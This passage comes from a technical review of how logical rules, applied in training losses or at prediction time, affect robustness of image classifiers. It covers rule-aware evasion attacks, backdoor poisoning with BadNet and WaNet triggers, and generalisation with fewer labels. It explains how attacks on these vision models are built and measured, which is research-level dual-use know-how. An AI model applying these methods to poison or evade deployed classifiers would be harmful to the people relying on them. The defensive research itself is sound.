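| CIFAR-100 | Rule loss | 60.0% | 51.6% | 28.3% |
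| CIFAR-100 | Rejection | 57.4% | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rule loss and rejection | 56.7% | 59.5% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neural rejection | 59.7% | 54.2% | 30.4% |

With full access, the rule loss alone added 5 points on ANIMALS and 2 on CIFAR-100. Rejection alone added 24 and 5, and the two together added 48 and 12. The rule loss contributed much more when combined with rejection, probably because the program could use a stricter threshold. Training with the rules lowered the average rule loss on ordinary ANIMALS test images from 0.38 to 0.09, so a stricter threshold didn't reject more of them.

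Used alone, the rule loss raised accuracy on ANIMALS only from 12.9% to 18.0% under APGD-T, but from 21.9% to 51.1% under the weaker APGD-CE attack. APGD-CE follows the gradient of cross-entropy, while APGD-T uses differences between logits, so most of the 29-point gain under APGD-CE probably comes from gradient masking.

Neural rejection, the rival defence in the table, rejects images whose internal features lie far from those of the training images, without using any rules. On the fine-tuned network, it did about as well as rejection by rules alone and worse than the rule loss and rejection together. When only the last layer was retrained, it did better on ANIMALS than the best rule-based version, with a lowest accuracy of 55.5% against 47.8%. It also rejected almost no ordinary ANIMALS photographs, whereas the rule check lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points. A fair comparison would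 set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate.

### An attack that knows the rules

The fifth attack, the multi-label knowledge-driven adversarial attack (MKA), looks for an altered image x′ within the budget that minimises

max(l_p, −κ) − min(l_n, κ) + α · L_rule(x′)

Here l_p is the logit of the correct label that is closest to being switched off, and l_n is the logit of the wrong label that is closest to being switched on. The constant κ, usually 2, stops the search from pushing a label further once it has clearly changed. The last term steers the search towards wrong answers that obey the rules. In one example, MKA turned an albatross into an ostrich. The rule loss rose above the threshold, then the search brought it back below, so the program accepted the image.

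For the fine-tuned network with both defences, this last term made a large difference on ANIMALS. Accuracy stayed above 97% under three of the AutoAttack methods, which had full access to the network's weights but ignored the rules, while MKA reduced it to 60.7%. On CIFAR-100, MKA again reduced accuracy the most, but only by a fraction of a point more than APGD-CE.

Some protection thus survived an attacker with full knowledge, but 60.7% is probably too high an estimate. APGD-CE, which does not use the rules, reduced accuracy to 66.6% on the same network, and it beat MKA on ANIMALS when only the last layer was retrained. Its search procedure is better, with several restarts and adaptive steps. The natural next test would be to combine this search with MKA's rule term. The choice of α may also have weakened MKA. Melacci and colleagues chose the value that minimised the formula above, but a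 smaller α automatically lowers the total, so the procedure favours attacks that give the rules little weight. They also acknowledge that MKA always evades the check if the budget is large enough.

They reply that attackers will often not know the rules. This is doubtful for the kind of rules they tested, since anyone can work out that a zebra is a mammal, and the traffic code is public. An attacker without access to the network would still have to guess which properties it predicts, but could then train a substitute network to predict the same ones.

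### Which rules helped most

Rejection helped most on ANIMALS, whose sixteen implications come from a classic textbook example in artificial intelligence. Each of the seven animals has one implication in which its properties imply the animal, such as "bird and good flier → albatross". An attack that changes "albatross" to "ostrich" but leaves the properties unchanged violates this implication.

An attacker can evade even these rules by removing one property of the giraffe, without having to construct a convincing zebra. The giraffe rule has five conditions: ungulate, long legs, long neck, tawny, and dark spots. If an attack lowers "giraffe" to 0.05 while all five conditions stay at 0.95, the rule loss is 0.74. Lowering "long neck" to 0.1 as well reduces the loss to 0.08.

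The CIFAR-100 rules are sparser. They group the 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five and require each class to agree with its superclass. Changing "trout" to "shark" breaks no rule because both are fish. Changing "trout" to "tulip" without breaking a rule means changing the superclass too, but the two outputs tend to change together. Melacci and colleagues found that classifiers often gave attacked images a wrong class and its matching superclass, both with high confidence.

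PASCAL-Part has many rules, but each can be satisfied by any one of several alternatives. For example, a motorbike must have at least one of a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle. A bicycle may have all of these, so an attack can change "motorbike" to "bicycle" without changing the predicted parts and still satisfy every rule about the two vehicles. On this dataset, the rejection check worked better on networks trained without the rule loss. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts, since wrong part predictions also mislead the training.

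The three image sets differ in difficulty and budget as well as in their rules, so a test within one set is better evidence than a comparison across them. Melacci and colleagues removed the ANIMALS rules that mention mammals, those that mention birds, or both groups. Removing both groups leaves only four of the sixteen implications. Against attacks from a substitute network, larger rule sets gave better protection, though even the smallest helped. Against MKA with full access, the size of the rule set made no consistent difference.

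They also put errors into the rules. Some versions altered four rules or added four false ones, and another weakened four conclusions, for example from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger". Training on faulty rules lowered accuracy, and the weakened conclusions did the most harm. Rejection still helped, because the program adds up the violations of all the rules and most of the rules were correct. Rejection worked better on networks that had not trained on the faulty rules.

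### Later attacks that keep labels consistent

In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) showed how to control several outputs at once, using separate classifiers for different properties of a face. An ordinary attack on the gender classifier also lowered the accuracy of the glasses classifier from 98.69% to 88.42%. When they added a second goal of keeping chosen predictions correct, the attack could protect those predictions in many settings. An attacker who can decide which outputs change can also avoid contradictions between them.

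*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* studies attacks on classifiers whose labels form a hierarchy. A simple attack that switches off "bicycle" may leave "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" on, although the classifier no longer predicts any particular vehicle. A consistency check detects this mismatch. The improved attack first lists the labels that have to change. It goes up the hierarchy from "bicycle" and adds each parent, unless another label below that parent is still on, such as "car" for a car elsewhere in the picture. It treats the labels below the target in a similar way. PGD then switches off every label on the list and holds all others fixed.

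The experiments used two everyday photo datasets, with hierarchies of 35 and 116 labels, and three classifiers, one of which explicitly learns relationships between labels. The check caught the simple attacks, but the improved attacks succeeded and produced consistent predictions. This is evidence against using a sparse hierarchy to reject attacks. None of the classifiers was trained with a rule loss, so it remains unclear whether training with one would have made the consistent attacks harder.

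Later work on multi-label images has relied less on rules. *MultiGuard* uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, so that some of the predicted labels provably stay the same under small perturbations. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) compares nine attack algorithms, eight of them adapted from single-label problems, that try to make a classifier return as many labels as possible. A rule that some labels exclude each other should easily catch such an attack, but not an attack that replaces the label "trout" with "shark".

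Melacci and colleagues planned to combine their rules with adversarial training, hoping to make attacks break the rules more strongly. NeuroShield later combined the two on traffic signs, but it also trains the network to obey the rules on attacked images. If this succeeds, broken rules no longer reveal an attack, so the classifier depends entirely on predicting the correct class.

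## Rules in the loss compared with rules at prediction time

A rule loss is applied only during training. Other systems apply the rules to every image at prediction time, which makes answers that break a rule impossible or less probable. The rejection check that Melacci and colleagues used on animal photographs is a simple version, because it discards contradictory predictions without repairing them. A system that repairs them has to identify which prediction was wrong, and under attack it may pick the wrong one.

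### One attacked image, two wrong digits

Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, works through a small example. Two photographs show handwritten digits between 1 and 4, and a rule states that the digits add up to 5. Only four answers obey it: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The photographs actually show a 1 and a 4, and one network reads both. It gives these probabilities:

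| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.251 |
| First, after an attack | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The system multiplies the two probabilities for each permitted pair, gives every other pair a probability of zero, and divides by the total so the results add up to one. Before the attack, (1, 4) gets 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.226 and (2, 3) gets 0.1 × 0.2497 = 0.025. After the division, these become 0.90 and 0.10. The rule raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.226 to 0.90, although the network gave 3 and 4 nearly equal probabilities for the second image.

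The attack alters only the first image. Without the rule, the most probable answer is now (2, 4), which has one wrong digit. With the rule, (1, 4) gets 0.1 × 0.251 = 0.025 and (2, 3) gets 0.9 × 0.2497 = 0.225, so the system returns (2, 3) with a probability of 0.90. This answer obeys the rule, but both of its digits are wrong.

The same rule can also undo an attack. Suppose the second image is clear and the network gives it 0.95 for "4" and 0.03 for "3". The products after the attack are then 0.095 for (1, 4) and 0.027 for (2, 3), and the system returns the correct pair with a probability of 0.78. The rule changes the prediction with weaker evidence to fit the one with stronger evidence, whether or not an attacker produced that evidence. This attack makes "2" nine times as probable as "1" in the first image, so the rule corrects the error only if "4" is more than nine times as probable as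 "3" in the second.

Teso concludes that every network and the combined model must be robust, because an error in one network still spreads to the others. An attacker who knows the rule might also use it to change the answer for an image they cannot modify. In this example, a network trained with a rule loss but used without the rule would return (2, 4), which breaks the rule but contains only one mistake.

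### Separate detectors for a sign's shape and content

For road signs, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system called KEMLP that weighs the evidence from several models. A main model classifies the sign, and weaker auxiliary models recognise its shape and content. Each auxiliary model has a rule that connects it to the class:

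- A permissive model detects something sufficient for the class. If it finds the word "STOP", the sign is a stop sign.
- A preventative model detects something necessary for the class. If the sign is a stop sign, the model should find an octagon.

KEMLP scores each possible answer by adding the weights of the rules it satisfies, plus the weight of the main model if the answer agrees with it. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", the formula reduces to

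log-odds of "stop" = b ± w + Σ wᵢ − Σ wⱼ

Here b is a constant and w is the weight of the main model, which is added if that model returns "stop" and subtracted if it does not. The first sum covers the permissive models that detected their feature, and the second covers the preventative models that did not detect theirs. The other auxiliary models do not appear because their rules hold for both answers.

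The following made-up case uses a weight of 2 for the main model, 3 for a text reader (permissive) and 3 for an octagon detector (preventative), with b = 0:

| Image | Main model | "STOP" found | Octagon found | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | stop | yes | yes | 0.99 |
| Stop sign, main model attacked | other | yes | yes | 0.73 |
| Stop sign, main model attacked and text covered | other | no | yes | 0.12 |
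| Speed limit, main model attacked | stop | no | no | 0.27 |
| Speed limit, main model and octagon detector attacked | stop | no | yes | 0.88 |

In the third row, the detector still finds the octagon, but this does not help because the rule "stop implies octagon" can only count against a stop sign. For German signs, the designer could add the reverse rule, "octagon implies stop", so that finding an octagon would count in favour of a stop sign.

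KEMLP learns the weights from training data by maximum likelihood. If the data contained only clean photographs and the main model were right on 99% of them, the main model's weight would be about log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, enough to outweigh the text reader. The weights therefore suit an attack only if the training data also reflect how unreliable each model becomes under attack.

Gürel and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, KEMLP has a higher average accuracy over clean and attacked images than the main model alone, even if the auxiliary models are weak. The proof assumes that the models make independent errors given the true class and whether the image was attacked. Suppose an attack misleads each of two models on 30% of images. Both fail on 9% of images if their errors are independent, but on 30% if the same images mislead both. An adaptive attacker would look for attacks that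 mislead both models.

The experiments compared KEMLP with its main models alone, including models adversarially trained on small pixel changes or on occlusions that cover part of the image. The tests used common image corruptions and several kinds of attack, both with and without access to the models' weights: stickers and other physical attacks, PGD-style attacks with a fixed budget, and attack types that the defences had not trained on. KEMLP was more robust than the baselines in all these categories, and its clean accuracy was similar or higher. The range of tests is the main strength of the evidence, because adversarial training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another.

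KEMLP's gain may come as much from its extra models as from its rules. Separately trained models can correct one another's errors in any ensemble, even one without logic. Comparing KEMLP with a vote among the same number of ordinary sign classifiers, matched in total size, could isolate the effect of the rules. A rule loss on a single network has no extra models to benefit from.

### A class computed only from attributes

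In KEMLP, the main model still sees the whole image and can outvote the rest. A neural probabilistic circuit has no such model. Neural networks first predict attributes, such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit then computes the class from them. The circuit is a network of sums and products that stores how often attributes and classes occur together. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, give the class probability as

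P(y | x) = Σₐ [ Π ₖ P(aₖ | x) ] · P(y | a)

The sum covers every combination a of attribute values. The bracketed term is the probability of a for image x, and P(y | a) is the circuit's probability of class y given a.

An attacker can therefore affect the class only by changing attributes. Chen and Zhao prove that if the attributes are independent given the image, the class probabilities change by no more than the total change in the attribute probabilities, so the circuit adds no weakness of its own. But a single successful attack can still change the class probabilities greatly. If an attacker moves 0.9 of the probability from "red" to "blue", as much as 0.9 of the class probability can move with it.

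For example, a no-entry sign might have the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attack changes red to blue, most of the weight moves to (blue, circle, slash), a combination that may never occur in the training data. The circuit then has no good basis for assigning it to "no entry", although two of its three attributes still match that class.

### How much redundancy corrects an error

Chen and Zhao solve this problem in the way that error-correcting codes do. They count the attributes in which two combinations differ (the Hamming distance) and find the smallest distance d between the combinations of any two classes. The radius is

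r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Their improved circuit, RNPC, credits each class with all otherwise unused combinations that differ from one of its own in at most r attributes.

Suppose there are only two classes, (red, circle, slash) and (blue, square, arrow). They differ in all three attributes, so d is 3 and r is 1. The table shows how much weight the class "no entry" receives before the circuit's own probabilities come in:

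| State of the image | Red | Circle | Slash | Exact combination | At most one attribute different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Colour attacked | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Colour and shape attacked | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The correction leaves nearly all the weight on the correct class when one attribute is wrong, but puts most of it on the wrong class when two are.

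This also explains Teso's result. The permitted pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) differ in both digits, so their distance is 2 and their radius is 0. The rule alone can reveal that one digit is wrong, but not which one. Correcting one error requires a distance of 3. Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 have a distance of 1, so a single wrong attribute produces another valid sign.

Chen and Zhao chose test images with enough redundancy. In one task, the network reads five digits and the system returns their sum, but any two permitted digit combinations differ in all five places. Under PGD with a budget of 0.11 (about 28/255) against one digit at a time, accuracy fell below 40% with the ordinary circuit and stayed above 80% with RNPC. When the attack targeted two digits, the most the radius allows, RNPC was up to 37 percentage points more accurate than the best other model. Its advantage tended to shrink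 when the attack targeted more digits than that.

They also varied the radius r by hand. Accuracy under attack was highest at the value computed from the data. At r = 5, every combination belonged to every class, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. This model's output doesn't depend on the image, so a measure that counts only changes in the output would rate it perfectly robust.

### Redundancy on German signs

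Chen and Zhao's fourth dataset is a subset of the German benchmark with four attributes per sign and a minimum distance of 3. Two signs with the same shape and colour can differ in at most two of the four attributes, so the subset can contain only one speed limit and one red warning triangle. At most eight of the 43 classes could meet the distance requirement, based on the grouping given earlier.

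Even on these favourable signs, RNPC did no better than the ordinary circuit. Both resisted small perturbations better than two other models that also compute the class from predicted attributes, but this advantage faded as the perturbation budget grew. This happened because attacking one attribute also lowered the accuracy of the others, so a single attack exceeded the radius of 1. Chen and Zhao call this effect attack propagation, and it occurred even though a separate two-layer network predicted each attribute.

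They suspect that the attribute predictions relied on each other's features. In this subset, every diamond-shaped sign is also white, so a network can learn to predict "white" from the diamond's outline. An attack on the outline then changes the colour prediction as well. Attribute heads trained on labels from a hand-written table could develop the same dependence.

Chen and Zhao used adversarial training, attacking one randomly chosen attribute at each step and training on both the altered and the clean image. Attacks on one attribute then did much less damage to the others, and both versions of the circuit became more robust than the other models at every budget. The other models apparently were not trained this way, so the comparison does not show how much the circuit contributed.

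All these attacks also targeted attributes rather than the final class. An attacker targeting the class could look for the few attribute changes that lead to the nearest other class. The resulting prediction would satisfy every rule, like the consistent but wrong predictions that RLDL's rule loss rewards. RNPC's accuracies are therefore probably higher than they would be under an adaptive attack.

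### Poisoned data with and without a logic program

Backdoor attacks allow a cleaner comparison, because Corallo and colleagues trained a plain network and DeepProbLog with the same image encoder, data and optimisation. The two differed only in the last stage, where the plain network had a learned output layer and DeepProbLog passed the encoder's predictions through a fixed logic program.

In one task, the system receives a photograph of a handwritten digit and a separate number c between 0 and 9, and must return their product. DeepProbLog's encoder gives a probability p(z | x) to each possible digit z. The program then adds up the probabilities of all digits that give the product y:

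P(y | x, c) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with z × c = y

The attacker alters 10% of the training examples by adding a trigger to the image and replacing the correct product with a target. In the BadNet attack, the trigger is a small fixed patch. The attacker cannot change the number c or the program. An attack on a test image succeeds if the system classifies the image correctly without the trigger and returns the target when the trigger is added.

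| Target product | Success against the plain network | Success against DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.1% | 8.2% |
| 13 | 59.9% | 0% |
| 24 | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| 81 | 80.1% | 7.3% |

These are averages over five training runs. The large spread for the plain network suggests that in each run the attack either worked almost perfectly or failed completely. For example, an average of 59.9% with a standard deviation of 48.9 points is what three successes and two failures would produce. DeepProbLog's low figures vary much less, and they follow from arithmetic.

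### Reachability

The trigger can change only the digit that the encoder reads. The encoder does not receive c, so it cannot adjust the digit to suit c. The attacker's best strategy is to make every triggered image look like whichever digit z gives the target for as many values of c as possible. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target t as the share of cases in which this works:

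R(t) = max over z of Pr₍c₎ [ program(z, c) = t ]

The probability is over the values of c that occur in the test data. For multiplication, with all ten values about equally common, the results follow directly:

- **Target 0.** If the encoder reads 0, the product is 0 for every c, so the reachability is 1.
- **Target 13.** No two digits have the product 13, because it is prime and larger than 9. The reachability is 0. The target 7 would be reachable, since 7 × 1 = 7.
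- **Target 24.** The possible products are 3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4 and 8 × 3. For any one digit, only one value of c works, so the reachability is about 0.1.
- **Targets 1 and 81.** Only 1 × 1 and 9 × 9 work, which again gives about 0.1.

The results for target 24 show this limit. The attack succeeded on 13.7% of images when c was 3, 33.1% when it was 4, 36.7% when it was 6 and 14.4% when it was 8, and never for any other c. The encoder had evidently learned to read the trigger as several different digits. The four rates add up to 97.9%, so the average over all ten values of c is about 10%, and the attacker gained nothing by spreading the trigger over several digits.

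Addition has the same limit for every target sum, because each digit needs one particular c to reach that sum. On the three sums tested, BadNet succeeded at most 10.1% of the time against DeepProbLog and more than 99% of the time against the plain network.

In another task, the system classified a photographed garment, which the program required to suit the season of a second, known garment and to be worn on a different part of the body. For a bag, which is compatible with every garment except another bag, reachability was 81.2% and BadNet succeeded 81.6% of the time. For a T-shirt, which is compatible with fewer items, the figures were 60.5% and 58.8%. Reachability thus predicted the success of a strong attack well, and a designer can calculate it without training a network.

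### When the wrong answer obeys the program

The protection disappeared on the task closest to a traffic-sign system. From one image of a traffic scene, the encoder predicted 21 facts, and the program derived which of four actions (forward, stop, left and right) a car may take. There was no trusted second input. The success rates of BadNet were:

| Target action | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
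| Forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Stop | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| No action | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Forward and stop | 99.7% | 0% |

The program blocked only the contradictory command. It allowed a trigger to turn "stop" into "forward", because an attacker who controls all 21 facts can make either command follow from them. Reachability is 1 for every action the program permits.

An attacker who accepts any wrong answer has even more freedom. For these untargeted attacks, Corallo and colleagues increased each label by one. In the addition task, the encoder can learn to classify a triggered 5 as a 6, which raises every sum by one without breaking the rules of arithmetic. BadNet succeeded 92.6% of the time against DeepProbLog and 98.4% against the plain network. WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image as its trigger, succeeded more often against DeepProbLog (86.4%) than against the plain network (55.6%).

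With multiplication, by contrast, the encoder can increase a product by one while c stays the same only when c is 1, because it would need a digit z′ with z′ × c = z × c + 1. WaNet's success fell from 83.3% to 0.6%. BadNet still succeeded 51.6% of the time because a wrong product counts as a success even if it differs from the attacker's label. BadNet's results varied greatly between runs.

DeepProbLog's encoder still learned the trigger, but the logic program prevented the trigger from producing certain answers. When Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal features, triggered images formed a separate cluster even when only 1% of the training data were poisoned, earlier than in the plain network.

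### Student experiments with rules in the loss

Several bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tested backdoors on systems that apply rules through the training loss. Their studies are small, but they cover a case that the DeepProbLog experiments leave out.

Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, trained a small convolutional network to predict 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. In 10% of the training images, a small square served as the trigger and the labels falsely included "moustache". Semantic loss added rules such as "moustache implies male" and "moustache implies not beardless". With a weight λ of 0.2, the attack's success depended strongly on the rules:

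| Rules in the loss | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 98.82% |
| 48 rules that do not mention moustaches | 99.47% |
| 4 rules about moustaches | 99.89% |
| All 50 rules | 68.13% |

The four rules may have failed only because their loss was too small, since the software does not adjust for the number of rules. A larger λ made them effective, but both sets of rules then lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on attributes that are present and on those that are absent:

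| λ | Attack success, all rules | Balanced accuracy, all rules | Attack success, moustache rules | Balanced accuracy, moustache rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.86% | 77.56% | 99.27% | 78.21% |
| 2 | 9.40% | 63.15% | 41.91% | 73.09% |

The weak-premise effect explains why the rules can help against poisoning. In a poisoned photograph of a woman without a beard, the false label makes cross-entropy raise the output for "moustache". The outputs for "male" and "beardless" contradict this label, so semantic loss lowers the "moustache" output to make the rules true. More than 80% of the faces are labelled "beardless", so most poisoned images contain such a contradiction.

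The result at λ = 2 may be partly due to the network having almost stopped predicting moustaches, which occur in only about 4% of the photographs. Balanced accuracy over all attributes cannot rule this out. Becerra Merodio trained each network only once. With different trigger sizes and positions, success against the full rule set ranged from 68.13% to 78.23%. The headline figure is the lowest of these nine results, so the gain at λ = 0.2 may be nearer 20 points than 30.

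In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) used semantic loss on 45 attributes of 20 animals. The attacker warped the images slightly and replaced their labels with those of an impossible creature that has hooves and flippers, flies, and eats plankton. Clean accuracy approached 90% with every set of rules, but only a set that Hamar had checked by hand clearly weakened the attack. That set stopped working when the attacker poisoned more of the training data.

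Some automatic rules passed mainly because their premises were false for most animals. Hamar accepted "A implies B" if it was true for at least 95% of the animals. Suppose only two of the 20 animals eat insects, one big and one small. "Eats insects implies big" is then true for 19 animals: the 18 that don't eat insects and the big one that does. "Eats insects implies small" is also true for 19. Both rules pass at exactly 95%, although they contradict each other for every insect-eater. Checking by hand removed such conflicts and reduced about 500 rules to 300.

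Two other students attacked Logic Tensor Networks, which train a network by maximising the fuzzy truth of logical formulas. Chiru (2025), in *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, used pairs of handwritten digits. On a task that involves computing the remainder of a division, the attack's success rate reached at most about 15% when the attacker altered only the images. The rate rose to about 75% when the attacker also changed the labels, and accuracy on clean data did not fall.

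*Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* (Guranda, 2025) studied the BadNet attack on the same kind of model. On the project's poster, Guranda, Agiollo and Liang report 12% success for a 4-by-4-pixel trigger in the bottom right corner and 89% for a 6-by-6-pixel trigger. Success fell to 0% with triggers in both images, whereas Chiru's attack, which left labels unchanged, worked best with both images poisoned. Because the results vary this much with the trigger's size and position, they are weak evidence about the logic itself.

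### What carries over to a rule loss

DeepProbLog's best result is complete protection against impossible answers, because its program gives them a probability of exactly zero on every image. A rule loss doesn't provide this protection. It only penalizes impossible answers on the training images, so a trigger or a perturbation can still produce them at prediction time. Reachability therefore sets no upper limit on the success of attacks against a network trained with a rule loss.

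However, keeping the program would add little for an ordinary sign classifier. Each of the 43 classes is a valid answer with a valid set of attributes, and all the attributes come from the same photograph. As in the driving task, the reachability of every class is 1. A program could lower reachability only by using information that the attacker does not control, and Corallo and colleagues suggest adding such trusted context. For example, a map that shows a motorway could exclude "stop", but it would rarely exclude one of two plausible speed limits.

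The student results on semantic loss concern the same mechanism as a rule loss for signs, and they suggest that it can resist false labels if the rules cover the attacker's target and have enough weight. The false label must also contradict the other labels, which it doesn't when the attributes come from a table such as NeuroShield's. If an attacker relabels a stop sign as "speed limit 80", the table supplies the shape and colour of a speed limit sign, so the poisoned example satisfies every rule. If a person had labelled the attributes of each photograph separately, those labels would still record a red octagon, and the rule loss would penalise the false class.

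## What rules do for generalisation

A sign classifier also has to work on ordinary photographs that nobody has altered. Papers on rules often claim better generalisation, but the word can mean four different things:

- The classifier needs fewer labelled images to learn from.
- It makes fewer mistakes on new images of the same kind as its training images.
- It still works when the images change, for example because of rain, a different camera or another country's signs.
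- It recognises classes that its training images did not include.

A gain in one of these does not imply a gain in the others.

### Fewer labels

The best-known evidence on labels comes from Xu and colleagues (2018), who removed the labels from most of the training images and applied semantic loss to every training image, using only the rule that exactly one class is correct. The table gives the accuracy on test images. Ladder networks were the strongest rival method at the time for learning from unlabelled images.

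| Images | Labels | No rule | Semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 100 | 78.46% | 98.38% | 98.94% |
| Digits | 1,000 | 94.26% | 98.78% | 99.16% |
| Digits | all | 99.34% | 99.36% | 99.43% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 100 | 69.45% | 86.74% | 81.46% |
| Clothes | 500 | 78.12% | 89.49% | 85.18% |
| Clothes | 1,000 | 80.94% | 89.67% | 86.48% |
| Clothes | all | 89.87% | 89.81% | 90.46% |
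| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.13% | 81.79% | 79.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 90.96% | 90.92% | – |

The network did almost as well with 500 labelled pictures of clothes as with all the labels. The gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain because it comes from a single training run.

Although the rule contains no information about digits or clothes, it helps by making the network more confident on unlabelled images, which strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. This works if the network is right about most images of a kind, because it uses the same weights for the rest, and its answers on those tend to become correct too. If its first guesses are poor, the rule can strengthen mistakes, which is why Xu and colleagues expected little benefit without a good underlying network.

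Xu and colleagues got most of this gain without logic, using an older penalty on the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability. With this penalty, the network reached 96.27% accuracy with 100 labelled digits and 98.32% with 1,000, in both cases achieving about nine tenths of the gain from semantic loss. Semantic loss also works for complicated rules, for which the entropy penalty has no obvious counterpart.

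When the network was trained on all the labels, adding the rule made no difference. The network already fitted the training labels almost perfectly, so its outputs satisfied the rule and the rule's loss term was close to zero. The same reasoning applies to sign rules that only repeat the attribute labels.

Rules about attributes could in principle teach a network more than to make confident predictions. Melacci and colleagues came closest to testing this, on images of animals and everyday objects, but their baseline did not use the unlabelled images, and an entropy penalty might have produced much of the same gain.

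### New images of the same kind

When all images have labels, the reported gains are usually small. Mendez-Lucero and colleagues tested several losses for the exactly-one rule on images of digits and clothes. On digits, a network trained without the rule reached 97.60%. Semantic loss raised this to 97.78%, and their own loss raised it to 98.44%.

They describe the benefit as about one percentage point. That matches the results on the digit images, but on the clothing images accuracy rose from 75.00% to about 88% with every rule loss they tried. The 75.00% baseline is suspiciously low, since Xu and colleagues' network reached 89.87% on the same dataset without a rule.

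Even the gain on digits is uncertain. Mendez-Lucero and colleagues tried five weights for each loss and reported the best result, but the baseline had no such advantage. Their margins of error, such as ±0.24 points, match the sampling error for 10,000 test images, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. The new loss also favours an even spread over the ten classes, much like label smoothing, and comparing the two could show whether the logic matters. At high weights, accuracy with semantic loss fell below 10%; a network can satisfy the exactly-one rule perfectly by confidently giving the same answer for every image.

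Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin used more informative rules in *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026). They trained networks to predict a fine class, such as "rose", and a coarse class, such as "flower". If a network can't distinguish between similar fine classes, such as rose and tulip, it can assign belief to the set containing both. A t-norm combines the belief in each fine set with the belief in the matching coarse class, and the rule loss falls as the two beliefs agree more. The ranges below cover versions with different t-norms and other settings.

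| Images | Network | Fine class correct | Coarse class correct | Fine and coarse agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 85.7% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sets, no rule | 84.9% | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sets and rule | 85.8–86.0% | 92.5–92.9% | 97.3–97.9% |
| iNaturalist | Plain | 79.0% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| iNaturalist | Sets, no rule | 79.6% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
| iNaturalist | Sets and rule | 82.0–85.1% | 98.2–98.6% | 99.1–99.4% |

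The last two columns reflect both the rule loss and a correction made at test time. The program replaces an uncertain coarse prediction with the parent of a confident fine prediction, which directly raises the agreement. This correction does not change the fine class, whose accuracy rose over the plain network by at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 but by 3 to 6 points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

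The iNaturalist result is the largest gain here from a rule on fully labelled images, but the experiment needs to be repeated. Varying the t-norm and related settings changed accuracy by up to 3 points. Each version took about 23 hours to train, which limited how many the group could try.

Kilicdere and colleagues also claim better calibration on iNaturalist, but their table shows worse calibration for the fine classes. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 3.4% for the plain network and 6.7% to 9.2% with the rule. The figure of about 0.9% that they quote for the fine classes appears in the column for the coarse classes.

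Rules can help much more when the correct output is a complicated structure. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues predicted how people rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. Adding semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%, and the share that were entirely correct from 1.0% to 13.6%. A sign classifier has little to gain in this way, because choosing the largest logit always produces a valid class.

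### Another country's signs

No study appears to have compared sign classifiers with and without a rule loss on ordinary photographs from another country. RLDL comes closest. It was trained on a small set of German signs and tested partly on American stop signs, but those signs had also been adversarially altered. There is also little evidence on changes in weather or camera. KEMLP did well on corrupted images, but it applies its rules at prediction time rather than in a training loss.

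Two studies did use knowledge about signs to train networks for other countries, though without a rule loss. Monka, Halilaj and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Visual Models using a Knowledge Graph as a Trainer*, trained on the German benchmark and tested on Chinese signs. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts such as "danger sign, has shape, triangle". An algorithm converts the graph into one vector per class, so that classes with many common properties lie close together. Training then pulls each image's vector z towards the vector h of its class by minimising

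−log [ exp(h · z / τ) / Σₖ exp(h · zₖ / τ) ]

where the sum covers the images in the batch and τ is a fixed constant. No part of this loss tests whether a prediction breaks a rule.

Monka and colleagues report that the graph-trained network beat ordinary cross-entropy training in every experiment, especially when the test images differed greatly from the training images. Their results on everyday objects help to show how much the graph contributed:

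| Test images | Cross-entropy | Contrastive loss, no graph | Word vectors | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 64.5% | 56.2% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
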